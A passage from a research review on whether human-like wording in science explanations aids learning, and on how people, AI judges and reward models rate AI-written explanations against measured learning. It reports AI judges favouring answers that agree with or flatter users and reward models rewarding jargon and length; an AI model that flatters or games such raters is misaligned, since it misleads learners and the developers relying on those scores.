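There was no visible harm from the purpose wording or benefit from the plain wording. The groups were so small that only a large effect could have shown up, and even the drop in the third group could be due to chance. Most of the students already had the misconception before they read the text, and merely avoiding it in the text did not correct it.

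Later in the semester, the same students read new texts that corrected the misconception more prominently, under bold headings. Agreement with it fell from 59% to 14%. The texts may not account for the whole drop, because there was no plain text for comparison and the students had seen the question before. But the share of students' own explanations of resistance that used intuitive language, such as talk of purposes or human traits, was 45% before reading and 52% after. Students can apparently reject the idea that bacteria mutate on purpose and still use language that implies it.

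Pickett and colleagues measured what students believed, but not how clear they found the texts. If their result holds up, a rater judging whether an explanation will teach a beginner should look for an explicit correction as well as misleading verbs.

### Do students mean it?

*Anthropomorphism and teleology in reasoning about biological phenomena* (Tamir and Zohar, 1991) examined whether students take such wording literally. The position paper *Lifting the taboo regarding teleology and anthropomorphism in biology education* reports that high-school students who accept human-like wording do not necessarily reason that way. It argues that teachers should stop treating the wording as forbidden, partly because children will meet it in popular books and films anyway.

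An interview in *The secret life of the chemical bond* (Taber and Watts, 1996) shows how hard it can be to tell what a student means. A student identified as Jas, in the first year of an advanced chemistry course in England, said that a sodium atom wants to form compounds. When the interviewer suggested stronger and stronger versions, Jas agreed that the atom desires to form compounds, enjoys doing so and even decides to "after due reflection". But when the interviewer compared the atom with a single-celled animal, she said, "I think it just happens." A few minutes later she said that an atom left without a partner was probably jealous, but when asked directly what feelings it had, she answered, "No, nothing. None."

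The interviewer supplied most of the words, and a polite student might go along with a teacher's joke. Still, Jas kept returning to what the atom wanted, perhaps because she had no other explanation. A week later she easily passed her end-of-year chemistry test. Either her way of talking did little harm, or the test had no questions that would reveal the harm.

Taber and Watts also asked two students what they meant when they said that an electron in a bond "belongs" to an atom. One said he meant that the electron had come from that atom. The other was confused by the question and, when pressed, admitted that there was no way to tell a carbon electron from a chlorine one. An examiner who saw only the word "belongs" could not have told the two students apart.

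Studying a subject more doesn't reliably end the habit. Northeastern University's *Why biology students have misconceptions about science* describes a survey by the psychologist John Coley and colleagues, in which biology students agreed with common misconceptions nearly as often as other students did and were more systematic in the reasons they gave. The researchers conclude that biology teaching itself reinforces intuitive ways of thinking. But the survey compared different students at one time, so it can't establish that, or show that human-like wording is the part of the teaching responsible. In *Undergraduate students’ perception of cardiorespiratory physiology during exercise*, students who had taken physiology classes still thought in terms of purposes about 60% of the time, somewhat less than those who hadn't.

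### Shorthand for people who know the long version

Experts often use these metaphors. Yanai and Lercher (2020), in *The two languages of science*, defend them with an example from their own book, which says that a cancer gene "aims to secure an unfair advantage". They meant that a mutation that makes cells grow faster will spread to a larger share of the body's cells over time. They argue that the metaphor is easier to think with because human brains are practised at working out what other people intend. They recommend using such metaphors to invent hypotheses, which scientists should then put into plain language and test.

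One of Yanai and Lercher's discoveries began with such a metaphor. Cells that develop into sperm switch on a surprisingly large number of genes, even though doing so can damage the DNA. The researchers wondered whether the cells "want" more mutations, since evolution needs variation. A colleague checked and found that these genes had fewer mutations than the others. So they proposed that the cells "want" fewer, and found evidence that a repair process linked to switching genes on could be responsible. The metaphor suggested a good question, but it fitted either answer equally well, so they needed data to choose between them.

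Yanai and Lercher could drop the metaphor when they needed to because they knew the biology behind it. They concede that people without scientific training can't easily translate the metaphor back into biology, though they believe such readers still gain a powerful intuition. A beginner who reads that bacteria want to survive doesn't know the fuller explanation that the phrase stands for. The defence therefore works best for readers who already know the biology and need the explanation least.

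Some students supply the missing part themselves. Manneh and colleagues recorded nearly 12 hours of group work by first-year chemistry students in Sweden and found eight passages where human-like wording formed part of a longer explanation. In one, two students had to argue that noble gases hold on to their electrons strongly. They began by laughing that the gases are "satisfied" and "happy", then said that the gases don't want to let go, and from there reached the technical point that turning a noble gas into an ion takes a lot of energy. The students combined human-like and technical language in six of the eight passages and reached a reasonable explanation in three. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether they would have done better or worse without the human-like wording.

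Human-like wording may also hold people's attention. Taber and Watts cite classroom observations by Lemke in which engagement was about 20–25% during formal scientific talk and 80–90% when the talk became more human. Those figures measure only attention, and other informal talk, such as a joke about football, might have the same effect. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes a theory that human-like ideas spread through cultures because they are easy to remember and pass on. This is plausible, but a student could remember that the atom was "greedy" and still forget why the electron moved.

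### Picture books about cavies

The best experiments on human-like wording involve preschool children. In *Do cavies talk?*, Ganea, Canfield and colleagues (2014) read children aged three to five picture books about cavies (a kind of rodent), oxpeckers and handfish, animals few of them knew. In the first study, all 70 children saw realistic pictures. Half heard factual descriptions, and the others heard the same facts in a story where "Mother cavy tucks her babies into bed".

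After each book, a second experimenter showed the child a photograph of the real animal and asked questions about facts from the book and about human traits, such as whether cavies talk or handfish can feel proud. Children of all ages attributed more human traits to the real animals after the human-like story. They learned the facts about equally well from either version.

The second study used pictures of animals in human situations, again with factual or human-like words. It also included 18 five-year-olds who answered the questions without seeing a book. The table gives the five-year-olds' results from both studies. A higher score in the middle column means the children attributed fewer human traits to the animals.

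| Book | Human traits not attributed | Facts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic pictures, factual words | 0.63 | 0.98 |
| Realistic pictures, human-like words | 0.40 | 0.94 |
| Human-like pictures, factual words | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| Human-like pictures and words | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| No book | 0.50 | 0.68 |

The words seem to have mattered more than the pictures. It is less clear whether human-like books encouraged children to see animals as people or factual books discouraged them. When Ganea and colleagues compared all five groups, only the difference between 0.63 and 0.29 was statistically significant. The difference between the fully human-like book and no book (0.29 against 0.50) fell just short of significance.

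In the second study, children also learned fewer facts when both the words and the pictures were human-like. Most of the drop was among the three-year-olds, whose score fell from 0.90 with factual words to 0.75. Ganea and colleagues suggest that the story was so unlike real life that children didn't realise it contained real information. The researchers didn't ask the children which book was clearer or more enjoyable.

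*Darwin's tales* (Adler, Fiedler and Harms, 2022) cites research in which explanations based on what organisms want, but not those based on what they need, harmed children's understanding of natural selection. This supports keeping teleology separate from anthropomorphism, and suggests that "bacteria need to survive" is a smaller mistake than "bacteria want to survive", at least for children.

Much of this can't carry over directly to adults, who know that cavies don't talk. A single verb in an explanation is also much milder than a whole story. And adults are less inclined to see purposes in nature. Kelemen (1999), in *Why Are Rocks Pointy?*, found that primary-school children were more likely than adults to explain the properties of living and non-living things by their purpose. But Pickett and colleagues cite evidence that even scientists with doctorates show this inclination when they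 have to answer quickly.

Adults may share the children's difficulty when a subject is completely new to them. Someone who has never studied the immune system may read that its cells "remember" an infection, "recognise" a virus and "decide" to attack. Immunologists use "remember" and "recognise" as technical terms, but a newcomer cannot tell which of the three words to take seriously.

### When the subject is an AI system

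Nobody seriously disputes that atoms lack wishes, but people disagree about which words are metaphors when applied to AI systems. Freire and colleagues point out that even "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" presents the program as a speaker. They accept that describing an AI system as having goals or a memory can be useful, but hold that any claim that it understands or intends something needs separate evidence.

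In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2026), Chen, Kim and colleagues randomly assigned 470 American adults to watch one of three short videos or no video. All three explained how language models learn from data. One then presented the models as machines and described how they generate text, another presented them as tools for various tasks, and the third presented them as companions with intentions. Participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how much they thought language models had each of 40 mental capacities.

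People who had watched the companion video gave higher ratings than everyone else for thinking abilities such as reasoning and remembering (5.00 against 4.47) and for emotional capacities (2.15 against 1.62), although the emotional ratings stayed low. The overall difference remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the video mentioned. Viewers seem to have drawn further conclusions of their own, as a student who is told that an atom wants an electron might conclude that the atom is jealous.

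These beliefs did not make people more trusting. The companion group trusted the models' answers less than the tool group did (4.31 against 4.77). In a second experiment nine months later, 604 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional AI system. They gave the same answer as the system about 75% of the time, whichever video they had seen. The machine video did make people warier of self-contradictory answers. Its viewers accepted 57% of these, compared with 62% across all groups.

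The companion video told viewers that language models could be social partners, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of a passing phrase such as "the model thinks". The researchers also didn't test whether viewers understood how the models work, or ask which video explained it most clearly.

### Do raters prefer a motive?

The closest evidence comes from a 2013 study in which Talanquer gave chemistry students two explanations of why oxygen atoms tend to form two bonds. One was that they do so to satisfy the octet rule, which says that atoms tend to end up with eight outer electrons. The other was that oxygen has two half-filled orbitals that can take in electrons from other atoms. The Royal Society of Chemistry's *Students prefer teleological explanations* reports that 74% of students in the second semester of general chemistry preferred the octet rule. Even postgraduates strongly preferred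 explanations based on purpose over ones based on cause.

Neither explanation says the atom wants anything, so the students' preference was for an explanation that gives a purpose. The explanations also differ in content, and students had probably heard the octet rule so often that it seemed the expected answer. Students also have some reason for this preference. The Royal Society of Chemistry notes that explanations of this kind help students predict chemical properties correctly. *Explanations and teleology in chemistry education* (2007), an analysis of textbooks, likewise concludes that they have some teaching value but may lead students to apply a rule too widely. Talanquer's study didn't measure what students learned from either explanation.

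I have not yet found a study in which raters score the same explanation with and without a metaphor that gives things human motives. Cheng and colleagues found that people slightly prefer answers that sound less human, but an answer can sound very dry and still describe atoms as greedy.

A first test could use the two explanations of the circuit from the opening section, the plain one and the one that gives electrons wishes. One group could rate both for clarity, and two other groups could each read one version and answer the question about the second bulb. Those readers could also predict what happens once electrons reach the positive terminal. The current keeps flowing for as long as the battery maintains its voltage, but a reader who thought electrons moved because they wanted to reach the terminal might expect them to stay there and the bulb to go out.

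## How people rate AI-written explanations and what they gain from them

People's ratings of AI-written explanations match what they gain from them in only some experiments. Ratings seem least reliable when readers can't check the answer, or when the AI does work that readers would have learned from doing themselves. These experiments provide evidence on the first premise, that ratings follow perceived clarity more closely than learning. They can't show whether approachable features cause the mismatch, because none of them varies warmth, analogy or metaphor alone.

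The experiments also measure two different benefits. Some measure learning by testing people after the explanation is removed. Others ask people to answer a question while the explanation is still on the screen. People can do well on this second task by copying a correct answer, and may not learn anything lasting from it.

### Answering with the explanation in view

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, measured accuracy of this second kind on logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, and on visual puzzles in which people work out the missing panel of a pattern. For each task, the researchers picked ten hard items, six that the AI answered correctly and four that it got wrong. University students saw the AI's answer, alone or with extra information, and then gave their own. The table shows the results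 for the logic questions, with 20 students in each group.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Correct answers | Agreed when the AI was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | Clarity, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% | Not reported |
| Explanation by the AI | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% | 4.40 |
| Explanation by an expert | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% | 3.70 |
| The AI's probability for each option | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% | 3.74 |

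A developer could have trusted the ratings in this study, because the explanation students found clearest also helped them most. They did better than the AI, which scored 60%. A likely reason is that readers can check a written argument against the question, and a weak step can reveal that the answer is wrong. Students who saw the AI's explanation still failed to correct more than half of its mistakes. The advantage in correcting mistakes is less certain, because the paper reports exactly the same test statistic for it as for overall accuracy, which looks like a copying error.

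On the visual puzzles, however, adding an explanation to the AI's answer made no reliable difference to accuracy. Among 100 students, seeing the answer raised accuracy from 24.6% to between 53.5% and 60.5%. Students also rated the AI's fluent written explanations lower for clarity than a plain list of probabilities (3.50 against 4.42).

Explanations did make people more confident. In a smaller experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle on their own, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation, which was either written or a coloured map of the parts of the picture that mattered. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the answer and was 48.8% after they saw the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed with the answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 with the explanation. The physics students in Shao and colleagues' experiment likewise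 became more confident with analogies but no more accurate.

Cohen and colleagues think the explanations may have helped with the logic questions partly because both were in words. But they also used a different AI model for each task. ChatGPT-5 explained the logic questions, while the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet explained the puzzles and sometimes had trouble counting the shapes, so better explanations of the puzzles might have helped.

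### Helpful explanations of wrong answers

Readers who can't check an answer have to judge the explanation by how convincing it is. To create this situation, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high-school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged whether an AI's answers to eight problems were correct, and half of the answers were wrong.

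One group of 25 participants saw only the AI's answers. Four other groups of 25 each saw the answers and one kind of text: the model's full reasoning trace (the working it produces before its answer), a summary of that trace, an argument for the answer, or arguments both for and against it. After each problem, participants said whether the text helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. The acceptance rates in the table are calculated from the paper's published percentages.

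| Text | Rated helpful | Wrong answers accepted, when helpful / not helpful | Correct judgments, when helpful / not helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | 56.5% | 84% / 22% | 55.8% / 66.7% |
| Summary of the trace | 64.0% | 71% / 18% | 57.0% / 58.3% |
| Argument for the answer | 83.0% | 60% / 50% | 59.6% / 50.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 72.4% | 45% / 50% | 64.0% / 50.9% |

When people found a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted most of the wrong answers that came with it. A model trained on these ratings would learn to write convincing traces whether or not the answers were right. But when people read arguments for and against an answer, they judged more accurately when they found the text helpful, so helpfulness ratings were a better guide for this kind of explanation.

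The table doesn't prove that helpful explanations caused people to accept wrong answers, because someone who already believes an answer may be more inclined to call its explanation helpful. Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids this problem and gives much less alarming results. People who saw a reasoning trace accepted 54.0% of wrong answers and 75.0% of right ones, compared with 54.2% and 60.4% among people who saw only the answer. Palod and colleagues call traces and one-sided arguments "persuasive but not informative", which seems too harsh given these figures.

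In the group comparison, participants most often found the one-sided argument helpful, but those who read it accepted 58.0% of wrong answers, compared with 46.9% among those who read arguments for and against. Each figure rests on only about 100 judgments, so chance could explain the gap. If the gap is real, choosing the explanation that people most often call helpful would leave them worse at noticing mistakes.

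### Learning from explanations by AI

AI-written explanations can teach. In a mathematics experiment with 274 people, *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports a learning gain of 17% with ChatGPT's help and 1.85% with no help. The gain with ChatGPT's help was not reliably different from the gain with help written by human tutors. But such gains aren't guaranteed, since automated explanations gave no advantage over studying alone in the trial by Ai and colleagues. Ratings would therefore be useful if they identified the explanations that teach more.

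In *Exploring the Value of Diverse LLM Explanations in Introductory Programming*, Bernstein, Patel and colleagues (2026) collected ratings and test answers from 971 first-year engineering students. The students studied two short programs that use recursion, a technique in which a function solves a problem by calling itself on a smaller version of the problem. Each program came with three explanations by GPT-4o. In the generic version, the researchers sent the same request three times, so the explanations largely repeated one another. In the diverse version, one explanation described what the code does, one the concept behind it, and one the program's goal.

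Students then answered one multiple-choice question and one open question on each program. On the open question about the first program, 48% of students given diverse explanations were correct, compared with 40% of those given generic ones. The gap was also about eight percentage points on the other two programs, but it wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.095). On the multiple-choice questions, which nearly everyone got right, the generic group did slightly better on two of the three programs.

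Students who saw only diverse explanations rated them 3.68 out of 5 for helpfulness, and those who saw only generic ones rated them 3.55, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The ratings leaned the same way as the answers to the open questions, but too weakly to reveal an eight-point gain if there was one. This may be partly because these students had no other kind of explanation to compare theirs with. About half of all the students saw generic explanations with one program and diverse explanations with the other, but they gave a single rating for both programs at the end, so they couldn't say which kind had helped more. Up to a fifth or so of the students also said they hadn't needed or read the explanations, or found the code too easy.

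The experiment tested students immediately and had no group without explanations, so it can't show how much either version taught or how long the knowledge lasted. The comparison is still useful for deciding what to vary. The two versions had similar tones and lengths but differed in whether the second and third explanations added anything to the first, which a rater who sees one explanation at a time would miss.

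Divekar, Guerra and colleagues (2025) compared learning with ChatGPT and learning with Google in *Exploring The Interaction-Outcome Paradox*. Twenty university students wrote an essay on how the internet or the power grid works, spent up to ten minutes learning about it with one of the tools, and then wrote the essay again. They repeated this with the other topic and tool. Two science teachers scored the essays without knowing which tool the student had used.

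Students wrote longer and more varied requests to ChatGPT than to Google, averaging about ten words against five. They also asked ChatGPT more often to adjust the difficulty of an explanation, for example by using the simplest terms. Yet both tools improved the essays by similar amounts. The ChatGPT essays scored higher for accuracy (4.08 against 3.60 out of 5), but a combined test of all seven scores, including accuracy, found no significant difference. Divekar and colleagues note that a larger study by Melumad and Yun found that people wrote with less depth after learning from a language model.

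With so few students, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The students could also consult their notes while writing, so the essays partly measured the quality of those notes rather than learning. The scores don't include the students' opinions of the explanations, but they show that a richer conversation with a chatbot is weak evidence of better learning. A developer who treats long, engaged conversations as a sign of good teaching could make the same mistake as one who relies on ratings.

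### Practising with GPT-4 and sitting an exam without it

The clearest case of AI help harming learning comes from an experiment at a large high school in Turkey, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024). Nearly a thousand students took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam without books or computers. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

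The groups differed only in how they practiced. One group of classes used books and notes. Another also had a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, and a third had a tutor based on the same model. The tutor's instructions contained the correct solution and common mistakes. The tutor was supposed to give hints but never the full answer, to be encouraging, and to let students know they could solve the problem. The working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports students' exam results and what they thought after each exam.

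| Outcome, compared with books and notes | Plain chatbot | Tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Score on practice problems | 48% higher | 127% higher |
| Score on the exam | 17% lower | No reliable difference |
| How much students thought they had learned | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |
| How well they thought they had done on the exam | No reliable difference | Higher |
| How useful they found the practice | No reliable difference | Higher |
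| Exam time they would give up to have AI help | 2.2 minutes more | 3.7 minutes more |

Students with the plain chatbot did modestly worse on the exam, by about a fifth of a standard deviation, but didn't notice that they had learned less. Students with the tutor wrongly thought they had done better than they would have without it.

The chatbot made many mistakes, but they don't seem to explain the harm. When the researchers sent it the students' most common message, "What is the answer?", it gave a correct solution only 51% of the time. If students had learned wrong methods from the faulty solutions, they should have done especially badly on the matching exam problems. The errors lowered their practice scores, but the exam results showed no clear sign of further damage. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students were mostly copying. Current models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics,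 but students can copy correct answers just as easily.

Whether students' ratings matched their learning depended on what they were comparing. They overvalued AI help relative to books and notes. Between the two AI systems, they found practice more useful with the tutor, and the tutor group did better on the exam than the chatbot group, so a developer choosing between these two systems by ratings would have chosen correctly. Preference training relies on this second kind of comparison, because raters compare AI answers with each other and not with a textbook.

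The tutor's encouragement might have contributed to its good ratings. The experiment can't show whether it did, because the tutor also gave hints and had the correct solutions, and either could make practice feel more useful.

### A tutor that raised learning and engagement

Students can also learn more from an AI tutor than from a good class. Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning*, tested a tutor with 194 students in a Harvard physics course. Each student had one lesson with the tutor at home and one active class, covering surface tension and the flow of fluids. The median score was 2.75 before the lessons, 3.5 after the class and 4.5 after the tutor, so the gain was more than twice as large with the tutor. Half the students spent 49 minutes or less with the tutor, compared with an assumed 60 minutes of learning in the class.

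Students felt more engaged with the tutor (4.1 against 3.6 out of 5) and somewhat more motivated on difficult questions (3.4 against 3.1), but they didn't enjoy it significantly more. 83% said its explanations were at least as good as the human instructors'. Kestin and Miller had earlier worked on the Harvard experiment in which students learned more from active classes but felt they had learned less. This time students found the more effective lesson more engaging, although the questionnaire didn't ask them how much they had learned.

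The tutor's design probably mattered more than the fact that it was an AI. It led students through each problem one part at a time, and the researchers gave it worked solutions to keep it accurate. According to KQED, it was also instructed to encourage students to try a problem before it revealed the answer. Students could work at their own pace and get immediate feedback, which a lecturer can't offer to a whole class. The same explanations might have taught much less on a printed page.

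The size of the gain is less certain than its direction. The analysis includes 174 test results after the class but only 142 after the tutor. If less diligent students were more likely to skip the session at home, the tutor's results would look better than they should. The published version, *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), reports only that students learned "significantly more in less time".

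Students can also benefit from a chatbot that wasn't designed for teaching. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, with or without AI. Those with AI enjoyed learning more and did better on tests they took without it, immediately afterwards and, by a smaller margin, a week later. The gain lasted among students who used the AI as a tutor but faded among those who had it write for them. Ratings at the end of the first session would have come too early to reflect this difference.

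### When ratings are a good guide

People judge answers much more accurately when they can check them. In the study by Palod and colleagues, people who said they knew how to solve a problem judged the bare answer correctly 80% of the time. Those who didn't know how did so 47% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Learners usually don't know how to solve the problem, since they wouldn't need the explanation otherwise. The logic questions were an exception because everything a student needed to check the argument was on the page. A beginner who reads that a second bulb leaves the current unchanged has nothing comparable to check the claim against.

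Experts can fill this gap if they see the explanation in use. In a British classroom trial, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), human tutors reviewed each message from LearnLM, Google's AI model for teaching, before a student saw it. They approved the vast majority without edits, and students corrected their misconceptions as well as those with human tutors alone. The messages that experts approved also helped students, but since the tutors approved nearly all of them, the trial can't show whether they could have told good messages from slightly better ones.

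Ratings are also a poor guide when an explanation saves readers work that would have helped them learn. Readers see a benefit because they get the right answer sooner, and the lost learning shows up only on a later test. Students may already be losing learning this way on a large scale. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Cosyn and Kurd-Misto, 2026) analysed millions of records from an online mathematics program. Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, college students' time on word problems, which are easy to paste into a chatbot, fell by 26.9%, and they learned less. The study wasn't an experiment, so other changes in how students study could have contributed.

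Learners mostly did not mark AI tutors down for making them work, although the Harvard students had marked down active classes. Turkish students valued practice more with a tutor that withheld the answer, and learners in the fencing experiment favoured the tutor that asked questions. Learners may accept effort more easily when they get a hint as soon as they are stuck.

These learners had a problem to solve. A paid annotator who doesn't have one could think a reply is unfinished if it gives a hint and asks the reader to try the next step.

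## How AI judges and reward models score explanations

Developers use reward models in training, and they often use AI judges to decide which of two models writes better. In controlled tests, these AI raters over-reward signs of thoroughness or expertise, such as length and technical terms, more consistently than they over-reward friendliness. There is much less evidence on whether the explanations they score higher also teach more, and the closest test is one small trial.

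### From text to score

An AI judge's score depends on its written instructions, which developers can change. Ai and colleagues gave their judges a question, a reference answer written by a person and the answer to score. They instructed the judges to consider "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, and level of detail", write a short assessment and then give a rating from 1 to 10. Depth and detail both favour longer answers, and none of the six criteria concerns what a reader could do after reading the answer.

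A reward model has no such instructions and gives no reasons. It is usually a language model whose text output developers have replaced with a number. Training on people's choices adjusts it until the chosen answer usually gets the higher number. A standard formula turns the two scores, s₁ and s₂, into the probability that a person would prefer the first answer:

P(first answer preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂))

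If the scores are 2 and 1, the probability is 73%, and if they are 4 and 1, it is 95%. Only the difference matters, so a score of 2 isn't good or bad in itself. Any feature that is more common in the chosen answers than in the rejected ones can raise the score, even if it wasn't why people chose them.

### Changing one feature at a time

When a rater prefers answers full of technical terms, it is hard to tell whether the rater is rewarding the language, because those answers may also contain more knowledge. Researchers therefore compare rewrites that differ in one feature, such as the plain and warm circuit explanations.

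In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to add a feature, then rewrite the result to remove the feature. They compared the two rewrites with each other and left out the original answer. Rewriting can also change an answer in other ways, such as by tidying its grammar, and this method makes such changes to both versions.

They then measured how often a rater chose the version with the feature, and how often its choice differed from most people's. They needed the second figure because a rater could, for example, choose the longer version as often as people do but in different pairs. If both chose it half the time but never in the same pair, they would disagree about every pair.

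The researchers tested five features, using 100 pairs of answers for each, and three people judged each pair. The table compares the majority choices of these judges with the average for four reward models, all trained on the same preference dataset.

| Feature added | Reward models chose it | People chose it |
|---|---|---|
| List formatting | 89.5% | About as often |
| Broad, vague claims | About 61% | Much less often |
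| Extra length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Agreement with the user | Slightly less often than people | About half the time |

The jargon test bears most directly on approachability. It compared a version that used specialist terms with one in simple language that a non-expert could follow. People chose the simple version in about four pairs out of five, while the reward models showed almost no preference. On average, the models' choices differed from people's in more than half of the jargon pairs. These reward models gave plain wording too little credit, whereas critics of approachable answers fear that it gets too much.

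Three AI judges (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro) also preferred longer and vaguer responses more than people did. Their preference for agreement was even stronger: they chose the more agreeable version about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. GPT-4o had written these versions to validate the user's view and mirror their language, which is close to warmth. But every question in this test expressed an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy. A student who asks how a circuit works may have no opinion to agree with, though one who says the first bulb uses up current does.

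Length, jargon and vagueness can all make an answer's writer seem knowledgeable. GPT-4o wrote the vague versions under instructions to sound comprehensive by touching on many aspects without explaining any of them. The reward models may therefore favour features that usually accompany a good answer.

The data used to train the reward models support this explanation. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs of answers from the collection. When only one answer in a pair contained jargon, people had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time. But when jargon was the main difference between two answers, people chose the one with jargon only 20.9% of the time. In ordinary answers, technical terms probably accompany expert content, and people may have been choosing the content. A reward model is trained only on which answer won, so it can learn to favor the terms instead.

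The comparison with people has some weaknesses. Each feature was tested on about 100 pairs, so each percentage for people could be off by about ten points. For vagueness, three of the researchers served as the human judges, and the answers were about research on language processing. The published instruction for removing lists repeats the one for removing flattery, probably through a copying error, so that test is harder to check. Nobody tested what readers learned, so a longer answer that people rejected might have taught them more.

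The bias towards jargon was fairly easy to reduce. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs of answers without jargon, added some to the rejected answer in each pair and trained the reward models on the result. The models then chose the answer with jargon about 22% of the time, close to the rate for people, and their scores on a general test hardly changed. However, the aim was to match human preferences, and a reward model that matched them perfectly would also reproduce people's mistakes about which explanations teach.

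### Cheerful, angry and chatty answers

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, tested whether a feature can make a rater choose the worse of two answers. They started with pairs in which people had preferred one answer. For features of style, a language model removed the feature from the preferred answer and added it to the other. In their example of emotional tone, a cheerful answer calls it "wonderful and exciting" that 0.11 is greater than 0.9, which is false.

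The table shows how often a rater that had chosen correctly switched to the worse answer. The judges are Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini and Kimi K2, the four least biased overall.

| Feature added to the worse answer | Four AI judges | Seven reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Attractive formatting | 12.2–22.1% | 20.4–50.2% |
| Extra length | 11.2–30.5% | 12.5–38.2% |
| Specific details and technical terms | 1.4–10.0% | 7.8–38.2% |
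| Agreement or flattery | 8.1–14.8% | 10.5–20.5% |
| Emotional tone | 3.0–8.3% | 4.7–14.9% |

Emotional tone rarely led judges to prefer the worse answer, while formatting and length did so more often. These rates may be somewhat low, because Zhou and colleagues used another AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to remove rewrites that seemed to have made the worse answer the better one. That step could also have removed rewrites that Gemini misjudged because of the added feature.

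The test also can't detect a rater that penalizes emotional answers, because such a rater would reject the worse answer even more strongly and appear unbiased. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, avoided this problem by changing the tone of either answer. They used 150 questions in mathematics and science, each with a better and a worse answer, and versions of both in cheerful, sad, angry and fearful tones.

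The researchers tested seven AI judges and eight *typed decision models*, a cheaper kind of AI rater that gives a probability for each option without writing any text. The typed decision models normally chose the better answer about 99% of the time, but when that answer had an emotional tone, the typical model chose it only 42% of the time. Tone also swayed the AI judges released in 2026, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, no less than it swayed those from 2024.

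The two studies suggest that AI raters are more likely to penalise an emotional tone than to reward it. They don't show that the raters penalise cheerfulness, because the published result combines all four tones. One of the angry answers includes the line "Do I have to spell it out for you?", which a teacher would probably mark down too. The rewrites may also have made the answers less clear. Lukassen and colleagues warn that their results may not apply when a judge rates how helpful an explanation is to a lay reader, since tone may matter more there.

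GPT-4-Turbo wrote the worse of the original answers in this test to be correct but less clear and coherent. In two of the three published examples, it did this by making them chatty. One concludes that "the pen's a dollar, dude". The other explains the sequence 6, 10, 14, 18 as a game of hopscotch, in which the 100th term is 99 hops of 4 from the starting point. The better answer uses the formula aₙ = a₁ + (n − 1)d.

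The 2026 judges chose the better answers 94% to 98% of the time, which the benchmark counts as accuracy. The judges may be right, because the chatty answers ramble. But a ten-year-old might follow the hopscotch explanation more easily than the formula, and nobody has tested this. A developer who picks a judge by its score on such a benchmark could get one that rejects informal explanations even when they would suit the reader.

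Newer judges may no longer have the preference for length that Bharadwaj and colleagues found. All five of the 2026 judges gave a good answer a lower score when it contained padding, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding. Their prompt included an instruction to ignore length, which may partly explain the result. Lukassen and colleagues did not test reward models, so this change may not extend to the models that score answers during training.

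### Scores for analogies

In *Teaching Through Analogies*, Barakat and Kochmar (2026) had 12 language models suggest analogies and asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to score them from 1 to 3 on each of three qualities. *Coherence* is whether the comparison makes immediate sense, which is close to perceived clarity. *Mapping soundness* is whether the parts of the two things being compared correspond. *Explanatory power* is whether the analogy would help a learner, so its score is a prediction about learning.

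The models' first suggestions scored an average of 2.46 for coherence, 1.84 for mapping and 1.90 for explanatory power. By the judge's standards, many analogies made more sense at first than the match between their parts justified. The bare comparisons in geology textbooks have the same weakness.

Seven graduate students in AI and business then used the same scales to score 45 of the analogies, three for each of 15 ideas, from blood platelets to the Bill of Rights. They also ranked the three analogies for each idea by how useful they would be for learning. In the table, 0 means no correlation, or no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 is perfect. The average correlation for the ranking is calculated from the seven published figures.

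| What they scored | Agreement among students | Average correlation between judge and student | Range across students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.13–0.58 |
| Mapping soundness | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.12–0.51 |
| Explanatory power | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.27–0.68 |
| Overall ranking | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.13–0.71 |

The judge resembled some students much more than others. Its low correlations don't necessarily make it a worse rater than a student, since the students often disagreed among themselves. They hardly agreed at all about whether economics is best compared to a marketplace, a household budget or an ecosystem, though all seven ranked the analogies for platelets (a tiny repair crew, a Band-Aid and beads) in the same order.

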